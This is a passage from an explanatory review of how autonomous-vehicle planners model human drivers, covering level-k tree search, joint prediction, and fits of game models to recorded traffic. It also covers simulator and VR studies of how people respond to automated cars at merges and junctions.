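The method's weak point is the number of situations it has to handle. Describing two cars fully takes eight numbers, and a grid with 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion situations. Fisac and colleagues therefore simplify the upper layer, for example by recording only the distance between the cars along the road instead of both positions. Each extra car would add more numbers, so the work still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, and the method covers only one AV and one HDV. Fisac and colleagues solved the upper layer before the drive, but they expect that cars will eventually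 be able to solve it on the road, because a computer can work on every situation in a step at the same time.

During the drive, the lower layer looks up the value of the situation in which each half-second plan would end and adds it to the plan's reward, so the reward partly reflects what happens over the following seconds. This also helps the lower layer avoid settling on a plan that is better than similar ones but much worse than a quite different one, a common problem for planners that start from one plan and improve it in small steps.

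The layered method also drops Sadigh and colleagues' assumption that the human responds to the AV's whole plan. In the upper layer, the human responds only to the AV's current action and can try to influence its next one.

In one simulation, the AV came up behind a slower human driver in the left lane of a two-lane motorway. The stored values were high directly behind the human's car, so the AV closed in to press the driver to move over. If the driver stayed in the lane, the AV changed lanes and overtook. It behaved this way because its designers had given it a preference for being ahead of the human, and a reward that favoured courtesy would make it drive more courteously.

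### A faster search for eight cars

In *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine level-k reasoning with Monte Carlo tree search, the sampling method that Tang and colleagues applied to left turns. They tested their planner with up to eight cars arriving at a junction from equal distances. Each car has 15 actions and plans nine steps ahead, so eight cars have about 10⁸⁵ combinations of plans.

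The planner replaces the usual level-0 driver with a cautious starting plan, which each car calculates by assuming that the others hold their speed and direction. Level-1 cars respond to these starting plans, and level-2 cars respond to level-1 cars. The program assigns higher levels to cars in more complicated situations, rather than using levels to estimate driving style. Each car ignores vehicles whose paths don't come close to its own at around the same time, and the search discards unsafe actions before exploring them, leaving four or five of the 15 actions at each step.

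| Planner | Time, four cars | Collision rate, four cars | Time, eight cars | Collision rate, eight cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k tree search | 21 ms | 0% | 61 ms | 0% |
| Plain tree search | 60 ms | 10.7% | 117 ms | 21.6% |
| Nash | 75 ms | 14.1% | 89 ms | 35.2% |
| Stackelberg | 54 ms | 18.2% | 72 ms | 47.8% |

The first test had four cars, all turning left, and the second had eight, with four turning left and four going straight. In the eight-car test, 95.3% of the cars got through in the time allowed under the new planner, compared with 65.1% under plain tree search.

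Lin and colleagues say that their method reduces the growth in computation from exponential to linear in the number of cars. The measurements rule out growth as fast as the full joint problem's, but two measurements are too few to show that growth is linear. Doubling the number of cars nearly tripled the computing time, and the manoeuvres also changed between the tests. Much of the theoretical saving comes from level-k reasoning in general, which doesn't require the joint table. By the paper's count, an exhaustive level-k search for eight cars would score about 3 × 10¹¹ plans. Sampling reduces this to a few hundred thousand operations but can miss the best plan.

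A related University of Glasgow thesis by Lin (2026), *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, adds a test in which all eight cars go straight. The planner took 55 ms per decision and no cars collided. Lin acknowledges that the 10⁸⁵ combinations and the number of operations the program performs are not directly comparable, and that the planner was observed to decide in under 100 ms but is not guaranteed to.

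The thesis also makes it harder to credit level-k reasoning with the safety record, because the check for unsafe actions may have prevented most of the collisions in the four-car test. Without the check, plain tree search had a collision rate of 10.7% with four cars and 34.3% with eight, and its time per decision rose from 60 to 387 ms. With the check, a search that assumed other cars would hold their speed had no collisions with four cars. The thesis reports 21.2 ms per decision for that search, the same figure the conference paper gives for the level-k planner.

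The reasoning behind the planner is also open to question. Lin and colleagues argue that caution at level 0 carries over to the higher levels. In the merge game the opposite happens, because the best response to a driver who gives way is to keep going. The thesis makes the more cautious claim that safety at higher levels depends on how accurate the model of the other cars is.

The tests were also limited. The thesis ran each one 40 times, so even a test with no collisions could have a true collision rate as high as 7%. The starting positions varied by only 5 cm in either direction, so each test came close to repeating a single situation. Every car ran the same planner and knew exactly where the others were.

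In a later chapter, Lin replaces half of the eight cars with simulated human drivers, who follow the intelligent driver model with settings ranging from conservative to aggressive. The planner predicts one path for each of them and widens its safety margin where the prediction is less certain, so it doesn't have to evaluate every combination of driving styles. The collision rate stayed below 2%. These simulated drivers don't reason about the AV, so the test is easier than one in which the humans also try to get their way.

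### Forecasting the traffic without solving a game

The main alternative is a neural network that learns from recorded traffic how cars move together. It takes in the recent movements of everyone nearby and predicts a few likely futures for the whole scene, which engineers call **joint prediction**. It doesn't need to search through combinations of plans because it learned in training which ones tend to happen. If it can take the AV's intended manoeuvre as an input, the planner needs one forecast per manoeuvre, so 20 candidate manoeuvres require 20 forecasts whether there are two other cars or ten.

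Mustafa and colleagues' planner works roughly this way. But a learned forecast contains no payoffs, so it doesn't explain why a driver would yield. It is least reliable for manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings, such as an AV pushing into a tight gap. Some simpler planners in the same study collided because they overestimated cooperation.

The two approaches can be combined. Fisac and colleagues point out that a learned forecast could replace their lower layer and be guided by the stored values from the 5-second game.

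Large language models are a newer option. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, argue that the computation needed to solve games with many vehicles is a serious obstacle to using them on the road. Their program turns the scene into a short structured description, keeping only cars that are nearby or due at a crossing point at almost the same time. A language model then infers what the other drivers intend and picks a manoeuvre, and a conventional program tries small variations of the path. In a driving simulator, the system did better than traditional methods on safety, comfort and efficiency. However, Dong and colleagues list running in real time and avoiding invented facts among the unsolved problems of language-model drivers in general.

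Robotaxi companies have published some of their forecasting research. In 2023, Waymo described MotionLM, which turns the paths of cars and pedestrians into sequences of small movements and predicts the next movement for several road users together, much as a language model predicts the next word. MotionLM is a research model for forecasting, and in publishing it Waymo did not disclose how its cars choose their own path through a merge or intersection.

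## Do the models match how people drive?

In most of the tests so far, a formula or another game model stood in for the human driver. Sarkar and Czarnecki compared game models with recordings of real drivers. Their drone footage of midday traffic at a busy junction with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada, covered 3,649 vehicles, 264 pedestrians and 43,765 decision points. They focused on drivers turning left or right, who often have to fit in around other traffic, and tested 25 models on 12,526 games.

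### Manoeuvres first, then trajectories

In each game, a driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for an oncoming car or starting the turn, and then a trajectory, which fixes the car's path and speed for the next five seconds. A new game starts every second. The players are the turning driver, the drivers in lanes that cross the turning car's path, and the drivers directly ahead of those.

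The program solves the game backwards. For each combination of manoeuvres, it computes the trajectories the drivers would choose and the resulting payoffs, which fill in the payoff table for the choice of manoeuvre. The merge game is a table of this kind, and its Go/Yield payoffs could come from a smaller game about how hard M accelerates and how hard H brakes.

Sarkar and Czarnecki assume that people reason about each other only when they choose a manoeuvre, because there are few manoeuvres but endlessly many trajectories. Each driver then chooses a trajectory by the maxmax or maxmin rule, considering only a sample of the possible trajectories. The smallest sample contains one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre. A larger sample adds random variations around each typical trajectory. In **bounds sampling**, the driver considers the typical trajectory and the extremes, such as the fastest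 and slowest versions of the manoeuvre and those at the edges of the lane.

For the choice of manoeuvre, ten of the 25 models treat every driver as level 0, and ten use a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers. The other five use a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. All 25 allow for quantal errors, which make costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In the Nash models, let $\Delta_i(a_i)$ be what driver $i$ loses by choosing $a_i$ instead of the equilibrium action while everyone else plays the equilibrium. Then

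$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{-\lambda_i \Delta_i(a_i)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\lambda_i \Delta_i(a')}}.$$

If the game has several equilibria, the model calculates each action's loss from whichever equilibrium makes that loss smallest. In the merge game, M loses nothing by either going or waiting, because each action belongs to an equilibrium. The model therefore gives each action a probability of one half, however precise M is. If H is the cautious type, Go/Yield is the only equilibrium, so M loses 3 points by waiting and goes with probability 0.82 at a precision of 0.5. The model is informative only when something else, such as a hidden type or the positions of the cars, has already ruled out one of the equilibria.

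### The Nash models fitted best

Sarkar and Czarnecki scored the models in three ways. They estimated the precision $\lambda$, which is higher when drivers' recorded choices are closer to the model's best action. They calculated the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises each extra parameter. They also fitted each model to 75% of the games and calculated the probability it gave to the recorded manoeuvres in the other 25%, repeating this 30 times with different random splits.

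The Nash models with bounds sampling had the best Akaike scores. One of them had the highest precision, about 191, which means an average loss of about 0.005 points on a payoff scale from −0.75 to 1. The loss is this low partly because, when a game has several equilibria, a driver who plays an action from any of them counts as having made no error.

All but one of the Nash models also predicted the held-out games better than the level-0 and level-1 models. The exception, which considers a single trajectory for each manoeuvre, predicted worse than all 24 other models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore advise using a level-0 or level-1 model if an AV's computer has time to consider only one trajectory for each manoeuvre.

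This result seems to conflict with the laboratory experiments, in which few people played the equilibrium, but those people faced unfamiliar games, while drivers have practised turning at junctions for years. Drivers can also use traffic lights and priority rules to work out which equilibrium to expect.

The situation affected the scores more than the choice of model did. For drivers preparing to turn left, the 25 models had average precisions between 12.5 and 27.7. For drivers partway through a right turn, the range was 174 to 861, so even the worst model there scored far higher than the best model for left turns. A driver partway through a right turn has little left to negotiate with other drivers, while one waiting to turn left has to judge each oncoming car. The models therefore seem to fit worst where drivers interact most. The best model also varied by situation. Level-0 drivers who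 hope for the best outcome were the closest match for right turns in progress and for drivers who accelerated or braked hard.

The test covered only one junction, which had traffic lights. It included no drivers above level 1, so it didn't test the aggressive level-2 drivers of Tian and colleagues. It also included no leader–follower game or hidden types. Sarkar and Czarnecki also set the payoff weights by hand, at 0.5 for respecting pedestrians and 0.25 each for keeping clear of vehicles and making progress.

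### What the later tests changed

Sarkar and colleagues tested their richer level-0 drivers, accommodating and non-accommodating, on left and right turns from the Waterloo junction and from inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions. They counted how often each model could reproduce the driver's behaviour. For most of the models, they could set the driver's safety threshold anywhere from −1 to 1 to get a match. The older quantal level-k model had no threshold to adjust, and they counted a match if it gave the observed behaviour a probability of at least one half.

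| Model | Drivers matched, across the two datasets and two kinds of turn |
|---|---|
| Quantal level-k | 18–44% |
| Level 1, responding to the richer level-0 drivers | 51–65% |
| Equilibrium, allowing any action that is safe enough for the driver | 53–90% |
| Equilibrium, allowing other trajectories for the same manoeuvre | 22–45% |
| Accommodating level-0 driver | 82–92% |
| Non-accommodating level-0 driver | 8–18% |

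The first equilibrium model matched the recordings only by assuming very reckless drivers, with average thresholds between −0.84 and −0.94. Sarkar and colleagues consider their level-1 model more reasonable because it needed less extreme thresholds, so the ranking from the earlier test isn't settled.

The accommodating driver model matched most drivers, even though it ignores what other drivers want. Sarkar and colleagues did not find this surprising, since most people who are turning give way to oncoming traffic. It sets a high standard for a game model, which has to explain the remaining drivers as well as those that a simple habit already explains. The models did worst on left turns at Waterloo, partly because impatient drivers crept forward while they waited.

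The accommodating and non-accommodating model drivers together matched every recorded decision. Sarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the two describe level-0 behaviour well. But the pair could also be flexible enough to match any decision, since one prefers to wait and the other prefers to go.

The hand-set payoff weights were the subject of the next paper. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, worked backwards from what a driver did to the weights that would have made it the best choice. In their example, a driver turning right can wait or turn as another car speeds up towards the junction. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If $w$ is the weight on safety and $1-w$ the weight on progress, waiting is the better choice when

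$$0.5w + 0.1(1-w) \ge -0.9w + (1-w),$$

which is true for any $w$ above about 0.39. A driver who waits has therefore revealed only that they don't care overwhelmingly about progress.

They then used 80% of the recordings to learn how the weights vary with speed, place and manoeuvre, and predicted the drivers' choices in the other 20%. The learnt weights gave better predictions than equal weights for every model they tried, including level-k, Nash and Stackelberg models. The payoffs, which many comparisons of game models fix by hand, therefore affect the results whichever model the researchers choose. A model in which drivers follow the rule of waiting for everyone did worse than the game models. Faster drivers generally had lower safety weights.

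### One yield, several explanations

The 2023 paper also found payoff weights that could explain each of its 4,396 games, whether it assumed that drivers played a Nash equilibrium, hoped for the best outcome or guarded against the worst. Sarkar and colleagues call the problem "inherently under-specified", because different combinations of reasoning and payoffs explain the same action. Statisticians call this an **identification problem**. More recordings of the same kind don't solve it, because each new one also fits all the explanations.

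Suppose a recording of the merge game shows that M went and H yielded. H may be a level-1 driver who expected M to go, a cautious type who dislikes passing close to a merging car, a follower responding to M's commitment, or an altruist in the sense of Geary and colleagues, who puts a weight of 0.6 on M's payoff and 0.4 on their own. These four explanations differ only in what H would have done in other circumstances.

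| Why H yielded | What H does if M waits | What H does if H can commit first |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yields | Yields |
| Cautious type | Yields | Yields |
| Follower | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| Altruist | Keeps speed | Yields |

If M waits, the altruist keeps speed, because this is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 and yielding is worth 1. If H can commit first, the altruist yields, because M then merges ahead and this is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. If an AV hesitates after H has started to make room, a level-1 or cautious H will keep making room, but a follower or an altruist will close the gap.

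Even both observations together wouldn't distinguish the level-1 driver from the cautious one. That would require changing what H expects of M. If H learnt that M always gives way, a level-1 driver, who had yielded only because they expected M to push in, would keep speed, while a cautious driver would still yield. Geary and colleagues changed expectations in this way by telling people different things about the same AV program, but researchers can't do this if they only film traffic from above a road.

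A driver may also yield because the law requires it, as in the mixed simulation of Li and colleagues. In a model that allows for quantal errors, any yield can be a mistake.

The 2023 paper also tried giving drivers a safety threshold instead of weights. Combined with Nash equilibrium, this explained 97% of the roundabout games, compared with about 57% when drivers were assumed to ignore what others would do. At the pedestrian crossing, the figures were 100% and about 65%. At the signalised junction, assuming that drivers ignored others worked slightly better, with 72% against 68%. These results suggest that drivers do take account of others when they enter a roundabout. They are also stronger evidence than a perfect score from a model that can fit anything, because the threshold model is easier to prove wrong.

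### Social value orientation

Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, place driving style entirely in the payoffs. They borrow **social value orientation** from psychology, where it measures how much people care about their own results compared with other people's. An angle $\varphi$ represents a driver's orientation, and the driver maximises

$$\cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}.$$

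A driver at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weighs both drivers' payoffs equally, and one with a negative angle gains from the other's loss. The angle is similar to the altruism weight of Geary and colleagues, but it also allows for competitive drivers. In the merge game, H prefers Go/Yield to Wait/Keep if $\varphi$ is above 45°. At −45°, H scores yielding to M at 0.71 × 2 − 0.71 × 4 = −1.4 and a crash at 0, because the crash hurts M as much as H. This H won't yield even when M goes, and neither will any H below about −41°. An AV therefore can't get such a driver to yield by edging forward, though that might work on a level-2 driver who expects the AV to give way.

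Schwarting and colleagues estimate each driver's angle from their movements, then solve for a Nash equilibrium to predict their paths. This reduced the error in predicted paths by 25% on recorded motorway merges. The improvement is good evidence that a style parameter helps with prediction, but weaker evidence that the parameter measures how much drivers care about each other, because a reasoning level or a risk threshold might have accounted for the same differences between drivers.

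### How the simulators were checked

The two Michigan junction models were checked much less thoroughly against real traffic. Li and colleagues took two scenes, one with three cars and one with four, from a video of a signalised junction in Canmore, Alberta. They used only cars that had a green light or were turning right, placed simulated cars at the same positions and speeds, and ran the model. The simulated cars moved much as the real ones had. But the traffic lights had already settled most of the conflicts the model is meant to resolve, and a model with serious faults might still reproduce two scenes.

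Tian and colleagues reproduced two scenes from a T-junction in the INTERACTION dataset. In one, a level-2 car meets a level-1 car, and in the other, a level-2 car meets two level-1 cars. If each car can be level 1 or level 2, two cars allow four combinations and three cars allow eight, which gives some freedom to find a combination that fits.

They also compared average speeds in 56 recorded scenes with those in 2,000 simulations. The two averages followed a similar trend as the number of cars rose. The simulated cars were slower, partly because the model caps speed at 5 m/s and some real drivers went faster. The simulated speeds fell within the statistical uncertainty of the recorded ones, but that uncertainty was wide largely because there were only 56 scenes. Average speed is also a weak test of a game model, because it might hardly change even if the wrong car went first in every simulation.

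### Testing a model against itself

Tian and colleagues tested their adaptive controller on simulated drivers with the same six actions, payoff weights and one-second horizon as the controller. Each driver also reasons at one of the two levels the controller chooses between, so once the controller has identified a driver's level, its forecast is almost exact. The test shows that the controller can tell the two levels apart quickly enough to act, but not whether human drivers fall into these two levels.

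The merge game shows how much this can hide. Suppose M's software recognises two kinds of H, one that eases off and then yields and one that holds its speed, and the simulator contains equal numbers of each. M goes when it meets the first kind and waits when it meets the second, so it averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points and never crashes.

On a real road, one in five of the drivers who ease off may do so for another reason, such as looking for an exit sign, and then hold their speed. Going when the other driver eases off is then worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2, the same as waiting. The software that was perfect in the simulator now does no better than a car that always waits, and it crashes in one encounter out of ten. More simulations would not have revealed this, because the simulator contained no such drivers.

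He and colleagues' persuasive AV, Huang and colleagues' Bayesian planner and Chen and colleagues' hypergame were also tested against simulated people who behaved as each model assumed. Tests are more informative when the other driver comes from outside the model, as in Tian and colleagues' roundabout trials with people at keyboards.

### What the recordings contain

**Naturalistic driving data** are trajectories recorded from ordinary traffic. The oldest set still in common use, NGSIM, comes from a US government project that filmed California motorways in 2005, including the stretches of US-101 and I-80 used to test merging models. INTERACTION, released in 2019, covers merges, roundabouts and junctions in several countries. Researchers used drones to film German motorways for highD and German junctions for inD. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, released in 2021, comes from sensors on Waymo's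 own cars instead of overhead cameras.

The tests of game models used only a small part of these recordings.

| Recordings | Test | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Kang and Rakha's repeated merging game | 819 observations |
| NGSIM | Liu and colleagues' merging controller | 198 merges |
| INTERACTION | Tian and colleagues' average speeds | 56 scenes |
| Waterloo | Sarkar and Czarnecki's 25 models | 12,526 games |
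| Waterloo and inD | Sarkar and colleagues' richer level 0 | 1,678 games |

The last test found 1,678 games among about 10,000 vehicles, counting any encounter between a turning car and an oncoming one as a game. Only some of these were real disputes over who would go first. Crosato and colleagues define interactive behaviour as behaviour that would have been different without the conflict. A recording doesn't show what the driver would otherwise have done, so researchers have to guess which cases qualify.

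Easy cases make models look more alike than they are. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 recorded encounters, one car is so far ahead that every model predicts the order correctly. In the other 100, one model is right 80% of the time and another only 50%. Their overall scores, 98% and 95%, are only three points apart, although the second model does no better than a coin toss in the cases that matter to a merging AV.

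Overhead cameras also record only positions, from which researchers calculate speeds and accelerations. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and a car's recorded position is 10 cm too far forward in one of them, the calculated speed is wrong by 1 m/s. Such errors make it hard to tell exactly when a driver pressed a pedal, which a model of the driver's decisions has to predict.

### Pairs of drivers in a linked simulator

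An experiment can create as many conflicts as the researchers need. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people merge 110 times each. Each person watched the road from above on a screen and controlled one car with a gas and a brake pedal, but could not steer. The two cars came out of a tunnel on separate roads that joined 50 m further on, and neither had the right of way. The drivers had to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision, which carried a 20-second time penalty, longer than a trial.

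The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds so that the cars would always collide if neither driver reacted. In 11 set-ups, one car was up to 4 m ahead of the other at the merge point or up to 0.8 m/s faster, or the cars were level. The drivers collided in 28 of 990 trials.

The starting positions and speeds mostly decided who went first. One of the 11 set-ups gave neither driver an advantage, and its outcomes were split almost evenly. In five of the other ten, the same car went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, only one trial went the other way, and in the remaining four a large majority went the same way. A car was more likely to go first if it was ahead and less likely to if it was faster, probably because the faster car usually came out of the tunnel further back.

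These results are hard to reconcile with models in which the driver's style decides the outcome. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that differences in drivers' preferences help predict who goes first only when neither car has much of an advantage. They also criticise an earlier study of the INTERACTION recordings that labelled mainline drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed for it, because some of the "rude" drivers may simply have been further ahead.

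A good game model should reproduce this, since its payoffs depend on the cars' positions. If H is already several metres in front, H loses more by slowing down enough to let M in, and M loses less by waiting. Wait/Keep may then be the only sensible outcome for almost any driving style. The results fit Kita's early model, in which the cars' positions and speeds determine a single decision about who goes first.

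The speed records are a bigger problem for models that optimise continuously. Drivers pressed a pedal by a fixed amount, held it there, and then changed abruptly to another level, so their speeds rose and fell in straight lines. Many models assume that drivers constantly minimise the squared difference between actual and desired speed, which would produce curves instead. Siebinga and colleagues interpret the straight lines as **satisficing**, Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. On this view, drivers keep to a plan until it no longer works and then find another.

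This evidence counts most strongly against planners that adjust the controls smoothly. A level-k driver who chooses among a few fixed accelerations can also produce straight lines by choosing the same one several times in a row. But that driver reconsiders every quarter of a second and would switch whenever another action became slightly better, whereas people seem to tolerate a plan that is slightly worse than the best one.

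In most trials without a collision, one driver accelerated and the other slowed as soon as they gained control, which suggests that both had judged who should go first while they watched the cars in the tunnel. Each pair met 110 times, so they could also learn each other's habits, unlike strangers on a ramp. The view from above made speeds easier to judge than from a driver's seat, and the instruction to keep a constant speed may have influenced how people used the pedals.

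### A model based on risk

*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) replaces the game with a model in which drivers react to risk. Each driver has a plan for their own car and a belief about where the other car will be, based on its position, speed and acceleration. The risk a driver perceives is the probability that the two cars' positions will overlap. If it rises above an upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan. If it stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver goes back to normal driving. Otherwise the driver keeps the same plan.

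The researchers chose two thresholds for each of the 18 drivers and simulated all 990 trials. The model reproduced the straight-line changes in speed and the differences between drivers, some of whom hardly reacted while others made most of the speed changes. The simulations had 29 collisions and the human trials had 28. The model was less successful with speed differences, whose effect on how strongly the simulated drivers reacted was the opposite of their effect on real drivers. No human driver stopped completely, but in one set-up a simulated driver did so in two of ten trials, after accelerating and then braking when the other car was already braking.

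These results show that a model without equilibria or reasoning levels can describe merging in some detail, but they don't show that it predicts better than a game model. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same trials they used to evaluate the model, whereas Sarkar and Czarnecki kept some of their data for testing. The risk model could also explain driving style. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), changing only a driver's risk thresholds made the driver look more aggressive or more cautious. So if H yields to M, H may have a low tolerance for risk and may not have considered M's payoffs at all.

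## Do people respond to an automated vehicle as the models assume?

The drivers in the recordings and the linked simulator were responding to other people. An AV that plans with a model fitted to their behavior relies on people responding to it as they would to a human driver. They may not, because an AV can move differently from a human driver and people who know that software is driving may expect different things of it.

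### Three kinds of AV at a junction

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 New York drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset, steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met an AV 12 times at a four-way junction with yield signs, knowing that the other car was automated. The AV matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both cars arrived at about the same time, then followed one of three programs. The first never yielded. The second always yielded, slowing down and rolling up to the junction at a low, steady speed. The third adapted to the participant, using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

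In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed how the cars moved in these trials and counted who crossed first.

| AV's program | Person first | AV first | Share of trials with the person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 10 | 185 | 5% |
| Adapts | 116 | 84 | 58% |
| Always yields | 151 | 48 | 76% |

People nearly always gave way to the AV that never yielded, as a Stackelberg follower would, though they had little choice if they wanted to avoid a crash. The best response to an AV that always yields is to go, but in about a quarter of the trials with that AV, the AV went first.

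The participants' comments suggest why. Several could not tell whether the slow AV was waiting for them or driving on slowly. One called it pushy, because some drivers creep forward to hurry others along. Participants rated themselves about 0.4 points more hesitant on a five-point scale with this AV than with either of the others. A Stackelberg follower could not have told whether this leader had chosen Go or Wait, because its movement was compatible with both.

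The AV that never yielded caused little hesitation but the most stress. Participants found the adaptive AV the least stressful and rated its driving the closest to real traffic, at 8.3 out of 10 against 7.4 and 7.3 for the others. The experiment shows that people respond to how an AV moves. It had no human-driven car, so it does not show whether they would respond differently to one that moved the same way.

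Yang and colleagues' interviews fit poorly with models that assign drivers' roles according to the highway code. Asked how people decide whether to yield, 46 of the 50 interviewees mentioned who arrived first, 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning, and only four mentioned the rule that the car on the right goes first. Li and colleagues' junction model applies that rule before it considers who is turning, but most of these drivers would do the opposite.

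The participants' behaviour was less clear-cut. When both cars were going straight and the AV was adaptive, the participant went first in 19 of 25 trials when they were on the right, and in 7 of 25 when the AV was on the right. Some of that difference may come from the AV's behaviour, since it had learnt from human drivers too.

### Describing reactions without payoffs

In game theory, a **response map** gives one player's reaction to each of the other's actions. A best response is a response map derived from payoffs. Broaddus and colleagues instead let the map be any rule that depends on how both cars have been moving, and they estimate it directly from the trials.

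Their rule uses the positions of both cars over a three-second window. The window ends half a second before the present, to allow for the driver's reaction time. The driver's acceleration is then

$$u_H(t) = w_H^\top x_H(t) + w_{AV}^\top x_{AV}(t) + b,$$

where $u_H$ runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, $x_H$ and $x_{AV}$ list the two cars' positions during the window, and the weights $w_H$, $w_{AV}$ and $b$ are the numbers that minimise the squared error. With 20 positions a second and two coordinates for each car, there are about 240 weights.

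Broaddus and colleagues fitted a separate rule for each combination of junction layout, type of AV and order of crossing that had enough trials, which was 31 of the 42. To test a rule, they left out one trial, fitted the rule to the others and predicted the missing one. Each participant drove each set-up only once, so the rule was always tested on a driver it had not been fitted to.

The mean squared error was below 1 for all 31 rules, on a scale where the maximum is 4. This is an easy standard to meet, because a rule that always predicted zero acceleration would also score 1 or less. Broaddus and colleagues describe the errors as low for the great majority of rules. Two rules with very few trials had errors of about 0.6, which corresponds to a typical error of about three-quarters of full throttle.

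In 19 of the 31 groups, the rule reproduced the behavior expected of a driver who lets the AV through or goes ahead of it. For example, the driver braked as the AV entered the junction, waited while it crossed and accelerated as it left. Some reactions depended on the type of AV. In one layout where both cars turned left, people braked when the yielding or adaptive AV came close, but accelerated behind the AV that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to be gone in time. In another, people facing the always-yielding AV accelerated early, braked and waited, then accelerated again. They seem to have started to go first, then lost confidence that the AV would yield.

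Broaddus and colleagues drop the assumption of optimality because they consider it idealised, and because a rule without it can describe behaviour that no equilibrium predicts. Their rule has no payoffs, so it avoids the identification problem. Engineers can analyse a linear rule with standard tools, for instance to check whether two cars that react to each other will reach steady motion, although the 2026 study doesn't do this.

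The disadvantage is that the rules apply only to situations like those in the trials. A model with payoffs can predict how a driver would react to an AV that behaves in a new way, though the prediction may be wrong. Rules fitted to three AVs can't predict how drivers would react to a fourth. Each rule also assumes we already know who crossed first, so it can't predict who will, which is the most important prediction for an AV at a junction.

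The three AVs put people in different situations, so a driver with a single, more complicated rule would look as if they had several simple ones. Finding different rules for different AVs therefore doesn't prove that people reason differently about each one.

### When the AV tries to influence the driver

Sadigh and colleagues tested their 2016 leader–follower planner on ten licensed drivers, who watched the road from above on a screen and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. An ordinary AV had a reward for speed and for avoiding collisions. The test AV's reward added a term for the effect the researchers wanted on the driver. To make the driver slow down, for example, they subtracted the square of the driver's speed.

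When the test AV merged in front of drivers, they drove significantly more slowly than they did with the ordinary AV. When it blocked two lanes, they moved over to the side the researchers had chosen. When it edged backwards at a junction, significantly more of them crossed first. The drivers reacted in the direction the planner predicted, but their paths did not closely match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

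This is good evidence that an AV can influence people in a simulator, but weaker evidence that people choose the optimal reply to the AV's plan, because almost anyone brakes when a car pulls in front of them. The reversing is more impressive because drivers understood it even though nobody had programmed it as a signal.

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that researchers usually judge interaction-aware planners by collisions and efficiency, often in tests with simulated drivers. They propose also measuring how safe the human driver feels, how the driver perceives the automated vehicle's behaviour and how much effort the encounter takes.

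In one case study, 20 people drove in pairs in a virtual-reality simulator, with one car joining a single-lane motorway from a ramp. In half of the trials, the other car was an AV running the planner of Sadigh and colleagues, with a more realistic model of the car and retuned weights. The researchers told participants that they would meet only each other, so the differences between the two kinds of trial must come from how the AV drove rather than from beliefs about automated cars.

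| What the researchers measured | With the AV, compared with another person |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 3% of trials instead of 1% |
| How often a person on the ramp merged in front | Less often |
| Time spent looking at the other car | Longer, in both lanes |
| Feeling of safety at the end of the merge | Lower |

On the usual measures, the AV merged about as well as a person. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant, though 14 collisions in all were too few to rule out a real difference. People worked harder and felt less safe around the AV, and several described it as aggressive or hard to predict. The retuned weights may account for some of this, so the result doesn't show that every planner of this type has the same problems.

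The AVs had their own colours, and thirteen participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. When asked how this had affected them, five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. One driver let the AVs go ahead, and another overtook them so that the AVs' changes of speed wouldn't matter.

That split is a problem for He and colleagues' persuasive AV, which expects the human to take the opposite role to its own. Seven of these drivers reacted roughly that way and five did the reverse. The AV also assumes, each time it plans, that the human is undecided about whether the AV is a leader or a follower, which would be wrong for a driver who had already decided that it was reckless or timid. The AV has persuaded only simulated drivers so far.

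### Lane changes around Waymo's cars

Simulators remove the danger that makes people careful, so evidence from public roads matters. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) uses 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in which one car moved in front of another in the next lane. The AVs were Waymo's cars, and the dataset has no encounters between two AVs.

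Chung and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the drivers in each position into two groups, which they labelled cooperative and defective. Cooperative lane-changers took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 for defective ones, and turned and accelerated more gently. Cooperative drivers in the car behind slowed down, while defective ones sped up. The outcome counts give the share of cooperative drivers in each kind of encounter.

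| Position | Person dealing with a person | Person dealing with an AV | AV dealing with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane | 56.9% | 61.4% | 69.0% |
| Behind the lane-changer | 25.5% | 32.5% | 33.1% |

In both positions, people were slightly more cooperative towards AVs than towards each other. The differences are larger than chance would usually produce, but they may reflect where and when Waymo's cars drove rather than what people thought of the cars.

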